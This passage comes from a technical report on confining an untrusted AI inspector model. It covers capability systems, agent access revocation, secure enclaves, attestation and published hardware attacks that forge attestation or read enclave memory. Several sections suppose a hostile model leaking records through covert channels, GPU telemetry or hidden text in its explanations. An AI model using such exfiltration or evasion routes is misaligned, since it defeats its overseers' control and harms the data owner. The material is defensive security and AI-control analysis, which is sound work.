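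In *A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux*, Guzairov, Potanin and colleagues (2026) tested how well compartments resist attack in two operating systems adapted for CHERI, running on Arm's Morello prototype boards. The attacker controlled one library inside a program and wanted a secret that belonged to another part. The researchers did not allow the attacker to make direct requests to the kernel. They also ruled out forging capabilities because they assumed that the hardware worked.

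The researchers found four ways out of a compartment, which relied on two kinds of mistake. The dynamic linker, which loads libraries while a program runs, holds capabilities to every library and to the main program. On both systems, a hostile library could obtain those capabilities through an ordinary function for loading libraries. The researchers also found capabilities that other functions had failed to erase from memory. Their scanner searched everything a captured capability could reach for more capabilities, then did the same with each one it found. In the final demonstration, a malicious library retrieved a private encryption key from the main program.

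Guzairov and colleagues propose fixes, and a system that erases memory and restricts the linker would be harder to attack. But their scanner shows that leftover capabilities can be more dangerous than the leftover prompts described earlier, because a capability may lead to much of the program, while a prompt exposes only its own text.

### WebAssembly interfaces

WebAssembly, a portable program format first designed for web browsers, offers a similar arrangement in software on ordinary processors. A WebAssembly program, or module, works in its own area of memory and can reach the outside only through functions supplied by the runtime, the software that runs it. The module's file lists these functions as "imports". A module with no imports can calculate, but it has no function for opening a file or a network connection.

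The WebAssembly System Interface (WASI) defines standard imports for tasks such as reading files and telling the time. The runtime can give a module an open folder, and the module can open only what is inside it. For the inspection, the company could allow one import that reads records and another that passes a code to the gate, and leave out the network and the clock. The company could check the module's imports before running it, much as a client queries a constructor in EROS.

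The list shows only which functions the module can call, so the company also has to check what they do. An import called "read_record" could leak data if it fetched each record from a web address that the module supplied. A bug in the runtime could also let the module read or write outside its own memory.

### Taking references back

A workload that does one fixed job can keep the same references until it stops, but an AI agent may need a file or a network connection for only a few minutes of a long task. A capability system can withdraw access partway through, using a method Redell described in 1974. Instead of a direct reference to a file, the owner gives the program a reference to a small forwarding program, which passes requests on to the file. When the owner switches off the forwarder, the program keeps its reference but can no longer use it to reach the file. Any copies it gave to other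 programs stop working too. People have often claimed that capability systems cannot withdraw access, because nobody can remove a capability from a program that holds it, but this method doesn't require removing it.

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) applies the idea to coding agents with a system called PORTICO. In one example, an agent has to add a time limit to two connected source files. It starts with access to the first file, its test and the command that runs the test. When the agent tries to read unrelated packaging notes, PORTICO blocks it. When the agent requests the second file, a rule in the task's written contract allows this, so PORTICO issues temporary references for reading and editing the file. Once the tests pass, PORTICO withdraws these references and rejects any later attempt to use them.

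Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same access at the same moments but never withdrew it. PORTICO blocked all ten attempts to reuse old access. The other version allowed them all, which was almost certain because it had no way to block them. The more useful finding is that both versions completed the tasks equally well, so withdrawing access did no measurable harm in this small set of tests. In a separate comparison, showing the agent a wider range of possible requests raised the number of blocked attempts from 67 to 84, although no forbidden action went through.

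PORTICO depends on every action passing through it and on its catalogue correctly listing the effects of each tool. Those effects are difficult to list for a command line, where one command can change many files and open network connections. When actions run at the same time, withdrawing access may not stop one that PORTICO has already approved. PORTICO does not address covert channels.

An agent that has read a secret file still has the contents in its context after the company withdraws its reference to the file. If the agent later receives a network connection, it can send those contents out. To enforce a release limit, the company should therefore withdraw every reference that lets the agent send data out before the agent reads its first record, and start a new agent with an empty context for any later job that needs the network.

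### References that are too broad

None of these systems can detect whether the company has granted more access than the job requires. Broad references are convenient, and software often relies on them. Linux "capabilities", despite their name, are a fixed set of flags that divide up an administrator's powers. Miller and colleagues point out that one of these flags lets a program change the owner of any file on the system. A workload with that flag has far more power than one with a reference to a single file. Even a carefully chosen reference can become too broad if someone later puts new files in the folder it covers.

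Access to the accelerator is the hardest to restrict. A workload normally reaches it through a large driver and sends it programs that read and write memory on their own. CHERI has versions for three families of general-purpose processors, MIPS, Arm and RISC-V, but it checks only the instructions that those processors run. The main processor cannot check a pointer that a graphics processor follows in its own memory. The company can put a trusted program between the workload and the accelerator, so that the workload can request only approved calculations. The trusted computing base then includes that program, the driver and the accelerator's own memory protection, which together are far larger than the kernel whose code people have proved correct.

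## Running the workload in a secure processor

A secure processor is designed to protect the inspector's model and verdict from the company, which runs the machine. Labels, page tables and capabilities don't provide that protection. The processor runs the workload in an enclave, a protected area whose memory the operating system, hypervisor and administrators cannot read. The processor can also sign a statement about the software the enclave started with. An enclave can hold one process or a whole virtual machine, in which case it is called a confidential virtual machine.

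### How the processor keeps the host out

The company's hypervisor still controls which physical memory the workload uses, so the processor has to protect that memory from the hypervisor. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper on a service that runs AI models on private messages, explains how AMD's SEV-SNP technology does this. The processor encrypts whatever the virtual machine writes to its private memory, using a key that is unique to that machine and is never exposed to the host. A hypervisor that copies a page gets only encrypted data. The encryption also depends on the physical address, so a block no longer decrypts correctly if the hypervisor moves it.

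With encryption alone, a hypervisor can still put back an old copy of a page or make two of the workload's addresses point to the same page. SEV-SNP therefore keeps a table of who owns each physical page and checks it when translating addresses.

The processor also measures the virtual machine as it loads by computing a hash of its memory pages. The hash is a short fingerprint that would differ if anyone had changed a single byte. Remote parties can later compare it with the one they expect.

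The host still supplies the enclave's processor time, disk space and network connection, and can cut them off at any moment. The company could therefore stop an inspection it expected to fail. The inspector's only protection against this is the agreed limit on weeks without a usable verdict.

### What each product protects

Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, compare the main products, which differ most in how much they enclose.

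| Product | What it protects | What its users must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Selected parts of one application | Intel's processor and the code in the enclave |
| Intel TDX | A whole virtual machine | Intel's processor and firmware, and the operating system inside the virtual machine |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | AMD's processor and firmware, and the operating system inside the virtual machine |
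| Arm CCA | A whole virtual machine, which Arm calls a realm | The chip's maker, the firmware that separates realms, and the operating system inside the realm |
| NVIDIA's confidential mode (H100 and later) | Data and programs on the GPU, and traffic between the GPU and a confidential virtual machine | NVIDIA's chip, firmware and driver, and everything in the confidential virtual machine |

SGX has the smallest trusted computing base, but developers have to separate the sensitive part of their program from the rest. TDX and SEV-SNP can run existing software almost unchanged, but a bug in the operating system inside the virtual machine can expose everything there.

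NVIDIA's confidential mode works only with a confidential virtual machine on the main processor. A GPU has to hold the weights and the text unencrypted while it calculates, so a firewall on the chip blocks the host from reaching them. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) examines the design on an H100. Each GPU contains a secret identity key from the factory. The GPU and the driver inside the virtual machine agree on temporary keys, which protect the commands and data that pass between them. Most of the firmware is closed, so Gu and colleagues had to infer how it works from patents and from how NVIDIA's software communicates with the chip. Both sides in the inspector case would have to trust NVIDIA on points that outsiders cannot check.

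An attacker with physical access has more targets. Meta acknowledges that the H100 does not encrypt its main memory or NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, and relies partly on their speed and packaging to make tapping them difficult. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, can encrypt NVLink, but Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, found a remaining gap on a server with eight Blackwell B300 GPUs. The host still runs the software that controls the switches between the GPUs, and users have no signed evidence of what that software is or how it has set the routes. An inspector using such a server would have to trust the company on both.

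### Measure, sign, verify, compare, release

Remote attestation is a signed statement from the hardware that lets a distant party check which software an enclave started with. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by an AI security company and an AI developer, uses it to control access to a model. The model's owner encrypts the weights, and a key server releases the key only to an enclave that passes the check. With the AMD hardware that Meta describes, the inspector's version would go like this:

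1. The processor measures the first software to load, including the firmware, the kernel and the kernel's start-up options. That software then checks the hash of each later component before running it.
2. The enclave creates a new pair of encryption keys. The processor signs a report that covers the measurement, its own firmware versions, the enclave's public key and a random number that the inspector has just sent.
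3. The inspector's key server verifies the signature and follows a chain of certificates back to AMD. It also checks the random number, the firmware versions and whether debugging is off.
4. The key server compares the measurement with the value it expects for the agreed software.
5. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the key to the weights so that only this enclave can read it, and sends it.

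The GPU needs a similar check. In Meta's service, the virtual machine compares the GPU's signed measurements with reference values from NVIDIA and shuts down if they don't match.

The company should also check the enclave before handing over any records. Even though it owns the machine, it can no longer see what the workload is doing inside the enclave.

Step 4 is useful only if both sides know which source code produces the expected value. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that whoever compiles the program could secretly add something to it. The best remedy is a reproducible build, in which each side compiles the same source code and gets exactly the same file. If that isn't possible, the two sides can use analysis tools to compare the compiled program with its source, or accept a version that an independent group has built and vouched for.

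The inspector should run the key server. If it were on the company's machines, an administrator could change its rules and take the key. The server must also reject old versions of the enclave, because an attacker could start one with a known flaw, obtain the key and then exploit the flaw. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline until somebody needs it. For a weekly inspection, the inspector would connect it once a week and could check its log for attempts by the company to start extra runs.

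### What a valid report leaves open

A valid report proves that a genuine processor with known firmware started particular software. It doesn't prove that the software is free of malicious code or errors. It also doesn't prove that the software is still unchanged, because an attacker could later take over the enclave through a bug without changing the measurement. The report doesn't show the inspector whether the records are genuine either, because the company supplies them after the check.

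Even the narrow claim about what started can be wrong if the measurement misses something. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a security firm's review of Meta's service before its launch. The reviewers found 28 problems, eight of them serious. Four show where attestation can fail:

- The service loaded some settings after the measurement. An insider could have used one of them to load malicious code, and the report would still have been valid. Meta now checks these settings strictly.
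- The measurement left out the tables that tell an operating system what hardware it has. A malicious hypervisor could have invented a device with access to the enclave's memory. Meta's new start-up software verifies the tables.
- The check on security updates relied on the version that the firmware itself reported. Compromised firmware could have lied, so Meta now checks the version in AMD's signed certificate.
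- The report included no random number from the user's phone. Someone who broke into one enclave once could have copied its report and keys, then used them on a fake server indefinitely. Meta added the number.

Before the launch, Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 problems, partly fixed four, and chose to leave eight minor ones. None of the four problems above came from a flaw in the processor. The two sides in the inspector case could make the same mistakes even with perfect hardware, so they should agree on a full list of what the enclave reads from the host and either measure or check each item.

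### Protecting a program is different from confining it

An enclave protects a program from its host. A release limit also requires protecting the data from the program, which an ordinary enclave doesn't do.

Suppose the enclave has a normal network connection and the inspector's model can use it. The model reads the records, opens an encrypted connection to an accomplice and sends out everything. The attestation succeeds, because the processor really did start the software that both sides expected. The memory encryption also works, which leaves the company worse off than it would be on an ordinary machine. There it could have searched the workload's memory or examined its messages before encryption, but with the enclave it sees only encrypted data going out.

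The company still controls the cable, so it can limit the number and length of the messages. But a 16-byte message can hold a 128-bit key, and the company cannot tell whether an encrypted message contains a verdict or a key. The release gate therefore has to run inside the enclave, where the company cannot change the verdict, and the workload must not be able to control the gate. Both sides need to read the gate's code, and the measurement has to cover it. A sandbox within the enclave has to keep the model away from every exit except the gate.

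In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the enclave can communicate only through a fixed tunnel to programs on the host. Inside it, a general-purpose loader decrypts the weights and the user's text, runs the model and returns the answer. The weights arrive as data, so everyone can read the loader's code without seeing the model. The loader must use the weights and text only as needed to run the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the data owner's right to check this as optional, but they say that without it the data owner must trust the model's owner.

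The inspector case needs the audit, but the audit is not enough. In the published design, answers go back to the person who supplied the data, so an answer that reveals too much does no harm. The inspector's answers go to the other side, and even a loader that works correctly would deliver whatever a hostile model had hidden in a paragraph of explanation. The company therefore still needs a gate that allows only four verdicts.

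AI agents have more routes through which results can leave. Forough and colleagues point out that an enclave around the model doesn't automatically cover its tools, stored memories or the other agents it works with.

### Private AI services in use

Apple, Meta and Google run AI services that use protected hardware to handle personal data in their data centres. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the design of the earliest service, which began in 2024 on Apple's own chips. Meta's service runs on AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a service that combines AMD enclaves with Google's own accelerators, which Google has hardened to give similar protection. All three companies say that even their own staff cannot read users' requests.

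| | Apple | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored state | Deletes a request's data after replying; each restart also makes anything left on the data disk unreadable | Uses no database and no lasting KV cache; the phone resends the conversation with each request | Discards data when the user's session ends |
| Operator access | No remote login or debugging tools; only logs and statistics that Apple has specified in advance can leave | No remote login; text logs must match an approved list | No remote login, even in an emergency; data cannot leave unless a rule allows it |
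| Public software log | Lists measurements of all the code; Apple promises to publish the software within 90 days | Cloudflare keeps a log of hashes; researchers can examine the programs, but not the models or system prompts | Lists hashes of the application programs; in November 2025, outside inspection of the attestation evidence was still a plan |

The public logs make it hard for an operator to run different software for one person than for everyone else. Users' phones refuse to send data to an Apple or Meta server unless its measurements match entries in the log, and researchers can examine the software that the entries refer to. Google's servers check one another against values that Google keeps internally, so users depend more on Google and on the outside firm that audited the design.

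The log shows only that a particular version of Meta's models and system prompts is in use, and outsiders cannot examine how that version behaves. The inspector would want to keep its own model similarly secret, which gives the company another reason to rely on the gate instead of trusting the model to behave well.

The rules for operators' logs also limit what can leave. Meta builds its list of approved log messages into the software that the processor measures, so nobody can add to the list undetected. But Meta also exports figures such as GPU use, temperature and power draw. A hostile workload could leak data by deliberately varying these figures, even though they contain no text from users, much as Lampson's program varied the load on a shared machine.

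The services also make it hard for an attacker who controls one server to steer a particular person's requests to it, because a third party relays the user's first connection and hides their internet address. This doesn't help the inspector, whose model runs on machines that the company has chosen and knows well.

*How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025) offers an independent standard for services that process encrypted messages. Under it, no third party may see or use the messages or anything derived from them, and the service may use a person's messages only to fulfil that person's requests. The inspector case needs a different release limit, because the verdict is derived from the company's records and is meant for someone else.

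In June 2026, Apple announced that it was extending its service to Google's data centres, using Intel TDX and NVIDIA GPUs. According to *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, as well as using the enclaves, Apple applies its rules on operator access and public logs to the host's software and keeps a permanent record of the hardware. For components that could leak user data if compromised, attestation must depend on at least two sources of trust from independent suppliers. The inspector and the company could copy this rule, so that one manufacturer's leaked signing key would not be enough to fake a report.

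### How much speed it costs

Two studies in 2026 measured the performance overhead of confidential computing on Blackwell GPUs with Intel TDX. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same jobs on the same B200 server with the protection on and off. Yin and Wang ran similar tests on B300 GPUs. The two studies' estimates appear far apart, but they are closer when the effect of the hardware is separated from that of the software running on it.

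| Job | Throughput lost |
|---|---|
| B200: one GPU, standard serving software | 34–39% |
| B200: one GPU, software adapted for confidential mode | Median 1.2%, worst case 6.5% |
| B200: eight GPUs, adapted software, 2,048-token answers | About 3% |
| B200: eight GPUs, adapted software, 256-token answers | About 14% |
| B200: training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |
| B300: serving before Yin and Wang's fixes | 13–27% |

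The calculations run at almost full speed. In Yin and Wang's test, multiplying large matrices on a B300 was 0.2% slower. The delay comes from encrypting the data that passes between the main processor and the GPU. The speed of copying data to the GPU fell from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second, and copies that normally run at the same time as other work had to run in sequence.

Asad and Grunseid found that each command to the GPU also takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. When they simulated a model that sent 181 commands for every step of its answer, confidential mode raised the time per step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. That is closer to 20 extra microseconds per command, so the 12 is best read as a minimum. When the software bundled all the commands into one, the time rose only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds.

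In one test, Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the lost speed by changing a single setting so that the software stopped attempting overlaps that no longer worked. A redesigned loader cut a large model's loading time from 287 seconds to 8.4. Both pairs of researchers work for companies in the confidential-computing business, and Yin and Wang ran most of their main B300 tests only once. Differences of a percent or two therefore mean little, but the large effects are believable because both studies trace them to the same cause.

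During an inspection, the model reads a great deal and may write only one code. If the model is spread over several GPUs, this puts the performance loss near the high end of the range, because the GPUs exchange a lot of encrypted data while reading. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests with 256-token answers, the loss grew from 9.0% to 14.5% as the input grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. With a different model, divided among the GPUs in a way that needed less of this traffic, the loss fell from 11.1% to 1.9% over the same range. Any of these delays would be acceptable for a weekly inspection. If the model fits on one GPU, there is no traffic between GPUs to encrypt, and reading the records takes hardly any longer than without the enclave.

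## How secure processors have been broken, and at what cost

An enclave protects the inspector only if the processor keeps the host out. Researchers have found many ways past that protection on Intel's and AMD's server processors. Some require a few minutes of physical access to the server's memory slots, and others require only software that the company already controls.

What the company gains depends on the attack. If it can read the enclave's memory, it can copy the inspector's model and use the copy to prepare records that pass. If it can write to that memory, it can change the release gate so that every verdict is "compliant". If it can forge the attestation, it can pass the inspector's check with its own program, without breaking into the agreed enclave, and the key server will send that program the key to the weights.

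None of this exposes the company's records to the inspector while the company runs the machine. If a cloud provider ran it and sided with the inspector, an altered gate could fill the weekly message with any data that fits, such as a whole encryption key.

### Devices that fit between processor and memory

The processor encrypts an enclave's data before sending it to main memory, so it crosses the wires between them as encrypted blocks. An interposer is a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot to record or change the data on those wires.

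Battering RAM, a 2025 attack, uses an interposer that costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, where some of the researchers work. The interposer makes two addresses lead to the same memory, so an attacker can use one address to reach what an enclave has stored at the other. On Intel's SGX, the researchers used this to read and write protected memory. On AMD's SEV-SNP, as the test-equipment maker Keysight (2025) explains, they recorded the encrypted measurement of a legitimate virtual machine and replayed it while a malicious one was starting. AMD's hardware then attested that the malicious machine was legitimate.

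WireTap, also from 2025, only records traffic. WireTap's developers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University built a dictionary that matches encrypted blocks to their contents, according to Intel. This works for data with few possible values, because the same value in the same place is encrypted the same way each time. Intel acknowledges that attackers can use either device to target the keys that sign SGX's attestation reports.

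Both attacks worked on servers with DDR4 memory, an older type. The WireTap researchers then built a version for DDR5, the current type, for less than $1,000 and called it TEE.fail. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists three recent generations of its Xeon server processors as affected. The attacker must also control the operating system's kernel. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) says the whole attack takes three minutes. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) notes that TEE.fail can extract the key that certifies a machine's attestation on Intel TDX. TEE.fail also gets around a recent AMD feature that stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, because the interposer reads the same data from the wires.

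TEE.fail extracted attestation keys from machines that Intel's checks rated fully up to date. It then used those keys to run GPU jobs outside any enclave and still pass NVIDIA's attestation. A stolen key is worse for the inspector than a single look at memory, because the company could use it to sign false reports long after removing the device that extracted it.

TEE.fail can only record memory traffic, and its second-hand laboratory equipment had to slow the memory down, which makes the attack easier to notice. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a device that runs at full speed and can also discard writes. The parts cost $159 per device in a batch of ten, not counting labour or research. If a program replaces a 0 with a 1 and the device discards that write, the program later reads 0. The old value decrypts correctly, so the processor detects no error. Someone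 has to visit the server once to fit the device, and the rest of the attack runs from software.

On Intel TDX, the researchers discarded the writes that clear a new page table, which left entries of their own choosing in place. Their own virtual machine could then reach any address in memory. What they could do with this depended on a setting:

- In TDX's default mode, they could damage the encrypted settings of somebody else's virtual machine. Each attempt had a 50% chance of turning on debug mode, which lets the hypervisor read the machine's memory. They could then restore the original settings, leaving the owner with a valid attestation.
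- An optional mode called cryptographic integrity stops one virtual machine from tampering with data encrypted under another's key. The researchers could still overwrite the measurement of a virtual machine they had started themselves, so that it passed for a trusted one.

The optional mode would therefore protect the inspector's model once it was running in a genuine enclave, but it would not stop the company from later starting a false enclave and receiving the key to the weights. The attack's effects are more limited on AMD processors, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

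### Why the encryption allows this

These attacks exploit two weaknesses. First, the same data at the same physical address always produces the same encrypted block, as *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) explains. WireTap and TEE.fail depend on this repetition. Second, the processor doesn't check freshness, meaning whether a block is the latest one written to its address. Battering RAM's replays and DDRop depend on this missing check.

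A processor could fix both by keeping a version number for every block of memory and mixing it into the encryption. The same data would then look different after each write, and an old block would no longer match its version number. But in a server with 1,024 gigabytes of memory, an eight-byte version number for each 64-byte block would take up 128 gigabytes in total, far too much to fit on the processor. The numbers would have to go in main memory, where an attacker could put back old ones, so they would need version numbers too. Those would take up 16 gigabytes, the next layer two gigabytes, and the sixth layer four megabytes, which the chip might hold. Reading one block could then mean reading several others first.

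Early versions of SGX made checks of this kind, but only for a small region of memory. A language model's weights and KV cache can fill hundreds of gigabytes. Designers later dropped the checks so that enclaves could use all of a server's memory at a reasonable speed. Intel stated in 2021 that the simpler encryption was not meant to stop someone with physical access from tampering with memory or replaying old data. The decision was reasonable for customers who mainly feared malicious software, but it suits the inspector badly.

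### Protection that never switched on

Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, defeated AMD's SEV-SNP using only software. They controlled the hypervisor and the boot firmware, which prepares the machine before the operating system loads. AMD tells customers they don't have to trust either.

When the machine starts, a small security processor on the same chip fills in the table SEV-SNP uses to record who owns each page of memory. Its writes travel across the chip's internal network, Infinity Fabric, and the boot firmware sets some of the routing rules. Schlüter and colleagues used those rules to send the writes elsewhere. The platform reported that SEV-SNP had started successfully, but the table still contained whatever the hypervisor had put there.

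Part of the table protects the table itself, so the hypervisor could now edit it at will. In one test, the researchers switched on debug mode in a virtual machine that had already passed attestation. Each try had a 50% chance of working, and the virtual machine could not detect the failures. Over 1,006 experiments, the attack took an average of 1.97 tries and 1.59 milliseconds. In another test, they replaced a malicious virtual machine's measurement with that of a harmless one, and this worked every time. In the inspector case, the company could start the agreed enclave honestly, wait for the key to the weights to arrive, and take control of the model and the gate a moment later.

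The attack relied on two faults. The security processor did not check that the boot firmware had locked the network's rules, and the network applied its rules for devices to writes meant for memory. To stop the attack, the security processor has to make sure the rules are locked and then rebuild its own map of memory, because malicious boot firmware could have set misleading rules before the lock. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) gives release dates in November and December 2025 for fixes to its main server processors. Attestation reports show whether the fixed version is running, so the inspector's key server can refuse older versions. AMD rated the flaw 5.9 out of 10 and counted only a loss of integrity, which seems too mild for an attack that lets the hypervisor read everything in the enclave.

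The fix did not end attacks of this type. Giersfeld and colleagues found another, BreakFAST, that requires control of only the hypervisor. The hypervisor has the security processor carry out a permitted operation on what looks like ordinary memory, but the address now leads to an internal control device that the hypervisor is not allowed to change. This is another confused deputy problem, and the deputy is the security processor, the most privileged component on the chip. The researchers used the attack to switch off the IOMMU's protection of enclaves, after which ordinary devices could read and write enclave memory. It worked every time on two generations of processor and took between 1 and 25 milliseconds. AMD (2026) included a fix for a BreakFAST flaw in its May security updates.

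A later attack, *Mior* (2026), redirects the security processor's writes to a device such as a graphics card. The card can return the values it received, so the security processor's start-up checks still pass. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the attack gave access to a protected machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts, and a separate test forged an attestation. Mior does not rely on the flaw behind Fabricked, so an inspector who had required the Fabricked fix would still have been exposed.

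Skyfall, which became public in the same week of November 2026 as Mior, can expose secrets but does not change them. *SKYFALL* traces it to data that stays in the processor's cache, where privileged software can recover it using methods related to timing leaks. The researchers recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine, but they had modified its kernel to pause when the key was exposed. They expect a real attacker to get the same result by running the machine one step at a time.

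All these software attacks are on AMD, but that doesn't show that Intel's processors are safer. Schlüter and colleagues could study AMD's start-up checks because AMD has published much of its code. They wanted to study Intel's equivalent checks too, but gave up because those are secret and undocumented. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, had considered malicious boot firmware on Intel TDX and found no weakness, but it also complained about the missing documentation. There was no Arm CCA hardware to test.

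### Sending the connection to another machine

An attacker can also redirect the inspector's connection to another machine without tampering with the agreed server. An attestation report identifies the software and the type of processor, but not where the processor is.

Suppose the inspector has examined a server and sealed it in a guarded room. The company runs the network, so it can forward the inspector's connection to a second server in another building. This server is the same model but has an interposer in its memory slot. It runs the agreed software and signs the inspector's random number, so every check succeeds and the key to the weights goes to the machine that the company has broken.

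In a simpler relay attack, a false server forwards the inspector's challenge to a genuine enclave and passes back the enclave's report, but keeps the connection for itself. This works if the report isn't tied to the connection's encryption. The inspector's procedure prevents it because the report covers the enclave's public key, and the key server uses that public key to encrypt the key to the weights. This protection fails if the attacker can read the matching private key from the enclave's memory, or has stolen a signing key and can put any public key in a false report.

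The inspector should therefore accept reports only from chips on a list made before the room is sealed. AMD gives each chip its own signing key, and Intel says a platform's owner can identify its machines by the certificates they present. The list stops the company from using a second server, or a key stolen from a server bought for that purpose. It doesn't help if the company can steal the key from a listed machine.

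An attacker may also be able to forge a chip's reports using software alone. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes a software attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracts the secret seed from which a chip's signing key is made. With the seed, an attacker could sign reports claiming that the chip runs the latest firmware. Updating the firmware does not replace the seed, which is built into the chip, so the inspector's safest course is to refuse all Milan processors.

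### What the manufacturers fixed

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What researchers showed | Manufacturers' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Interposer (DDR4) and control of the host | Reading and changing SGX memory; forged AMD attestation | Out of scope; an optional Intel mode helps on newer processors |
| WireTap | Interposer (DDR4) and control of the host | Reading SGX data, including signing keys | Out of scope |
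| TEE.fail | Interposer (DDR5) and control of the host | Stolen signing keys; forged attestation | Out of scope |
| DDRop | Interposer (DDR5) and control of the host | On TDX, reading and changing memory in the default mode, and forged attestation in both modes | Out of scope |
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and boot firmware | Reading and changing memory; forged attestation | AMD fixes from November 2025 |
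| BreakFAST | Hypervisor | Reading and changing memory; forged attestation | AMD fixes announced in May 2026 |
| Mior | Hypervisor, boot firmware and a device such as a graphics card | Reading and changing memory; forged attestation | AMD security firmware dated August 2026; update for server makers planned for December |
| Skyfall | Hypervisor | Reading secrets left in the cache | AMD processor update dated August 2026; update for server makers planned for November |

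Manufacturers patch flaws that malicious software can exploit but generally decline to patch those that require physical access. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no fix for TEE.fail because the attack requires physical access, and its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same reason for not fixing Battering RAM. Intel declined to assign WireTap and Battering RAM the usual identifying numbers for security flaws. Red Hot Cyber reports that Arm told the Battering RAM researchers that its guarantees did not cover physical access either.

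The line between attacks that vendors fix and attacks they call out of scope is less firm than these replies suggest. In 2024, many of the same researchers published BadRAM, an attack that gave a processor false information about how much memory a module had. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* lists firmware fixes for it and recommends memory modules that nobody can reprogram. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* offers fixes for a physical attack while describing it as out of scope. New firmware could help in both cases. Battering RAM got past the BadRAM fixes because its device behaves normally during the start-up check and misbehaves afterwards. No firmware update can give existing processors a freshness check on all their memory.

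Intel recommends its cryptographic integrity mode against attacks like Battering RAM, and the inspector should require it where the processor offers it. But DDRop has since shown that the mode does not prevent forged attestation.

Even when a flaw can be patched, servers stay vulnerable until the fix is installed. AMD sends its fixes to server makers, who have to build them into their own updates, and the inspected company then has to install those. Mior became public in November, a month before AMD planned to supply the full update. In the meantime, the inspector can either suspend inspections or accept that the company may be able to cheat, and the two sides should agree in advance on which to do.

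### Who guards the server

Manufacturers and cloud providers reasonably argue that physical attacks are unlikely in a well-run data centre. An outsider would have to get past guards and cameras, find the right server among thousands, fit a device unnoticed, and also gain control of the host's software. A cloud provider that spied on its customers would risk its whole business, so ordinary customers have little reason to expect it to do so.

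De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that confidential computing is supposed to protect data from the provider as well. They also describe several ways past the guards: a technician with access to the racks could fit an interposer, a supplier could hide one in a server before delivery, or a government could order the provider to cooperate. Guards at one site don't protect against keys stolen at another unless the customer checks which chips it is dealing with. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes an attack that doesn't require entering the building.

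The argument for guarded data centres fails completely in the inspector case, because the guards work for the company being inspected. The company also chooses the server, knows when the inspection will run and already controls the host's software. It can take as long as it likes to fit a device, and $159 is very little to pay to avoid a verdict of "serious breach". *Proof of Cloud* (2025) concerns evidence of which data centre a confidential virtual machine is running in. Such evidence is useful to a customer who trusts one provider more than others, but proof that the server is in the company's own building would not reassure the inspector.

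The inspector therefore needs control over physical access as well as a secure processor. The inspector and the company could put the server in a room that neither can enter alone, with seals on the case and cameras that both can watch. They would inspect the memory slots before the first run and after any repair. The company needs these precautions as much as the inspector does, because an inspector left alone with the machine could install the same device and alter the gate to send out the records.

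## Confining an untrusted model inside an enclave

An enclave alone doesn't stop the inspector's model from sending out the company's records, so since 2016 researchers have built several systems that add a second barrier between the workload and the enclave's exits. Some put the barrier in the same enclave as the workload, and others in a separate enclave or in the firmware underneath.

### Ryoan

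*Ryoan* (Hunt, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) considers people who want to use an online service but trust neither its code nor the machine it runs on. The two might work together. Even without a network connection, code in an ordinary enclave could signal a customer's data to the operating system through the number and size of its file-read requests.

Ryoan runs the service's code, called a module, in a trusted sandbox inside an Intel SGX enclave. The sandbox is based on Google's Native Client, which checks a program's machine code before running it and rejects code that could access memory outside the program's own. Customers can inspect the sandbox and use attestation to confirm that it is running, while the module stays secret.

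In one of the paper's examples, a customer called Alice wants a health report from the genetic-testing company 23andMe, which uses a prediction program supplied by Amazon:

1. Alice checks the attestation, confirms which modules will handle the data and in what order, and sends it over an encrypted connection.
2. Ryoan labels the data as Alice's, and the first 23andMe module turns it into a list of health features. Once the module has received the data, it can no longer use the network, the disk or any other service of the operating system. It can still create temporary files, which Ryoan keeps in the enclave's memory.
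3. The choice of features is a trade secret, so the module adds 23andMe's label. Ryoan pads the list to a fixed size and sends it, encrypted, to Amazon's module.
4. Amazon's module makes the predictions. It can remove only Amazon's label, so it cannot release anything that belongs to Alice or 23andMe.
5. A second 23andMe module checks that the predictions don't reveal the trade secret, then removes 23andMe's label.
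6. Ryoan pads the report to a fixed size, removes Alice's label and sends the report to Alice.
7. Ryoan returns every module to the state it was in before it received the data.

In Ryoan, a module starts only after its whole input has arrived, and a formula agreed in advance determines its output size from its input size. Ryoan pads shorter outputs and cuts off longer ones, so the encrypted traffic reveals nothing to the host about the contents. The modules cannot form a loop, because a loop would let one of them process the same data twice.

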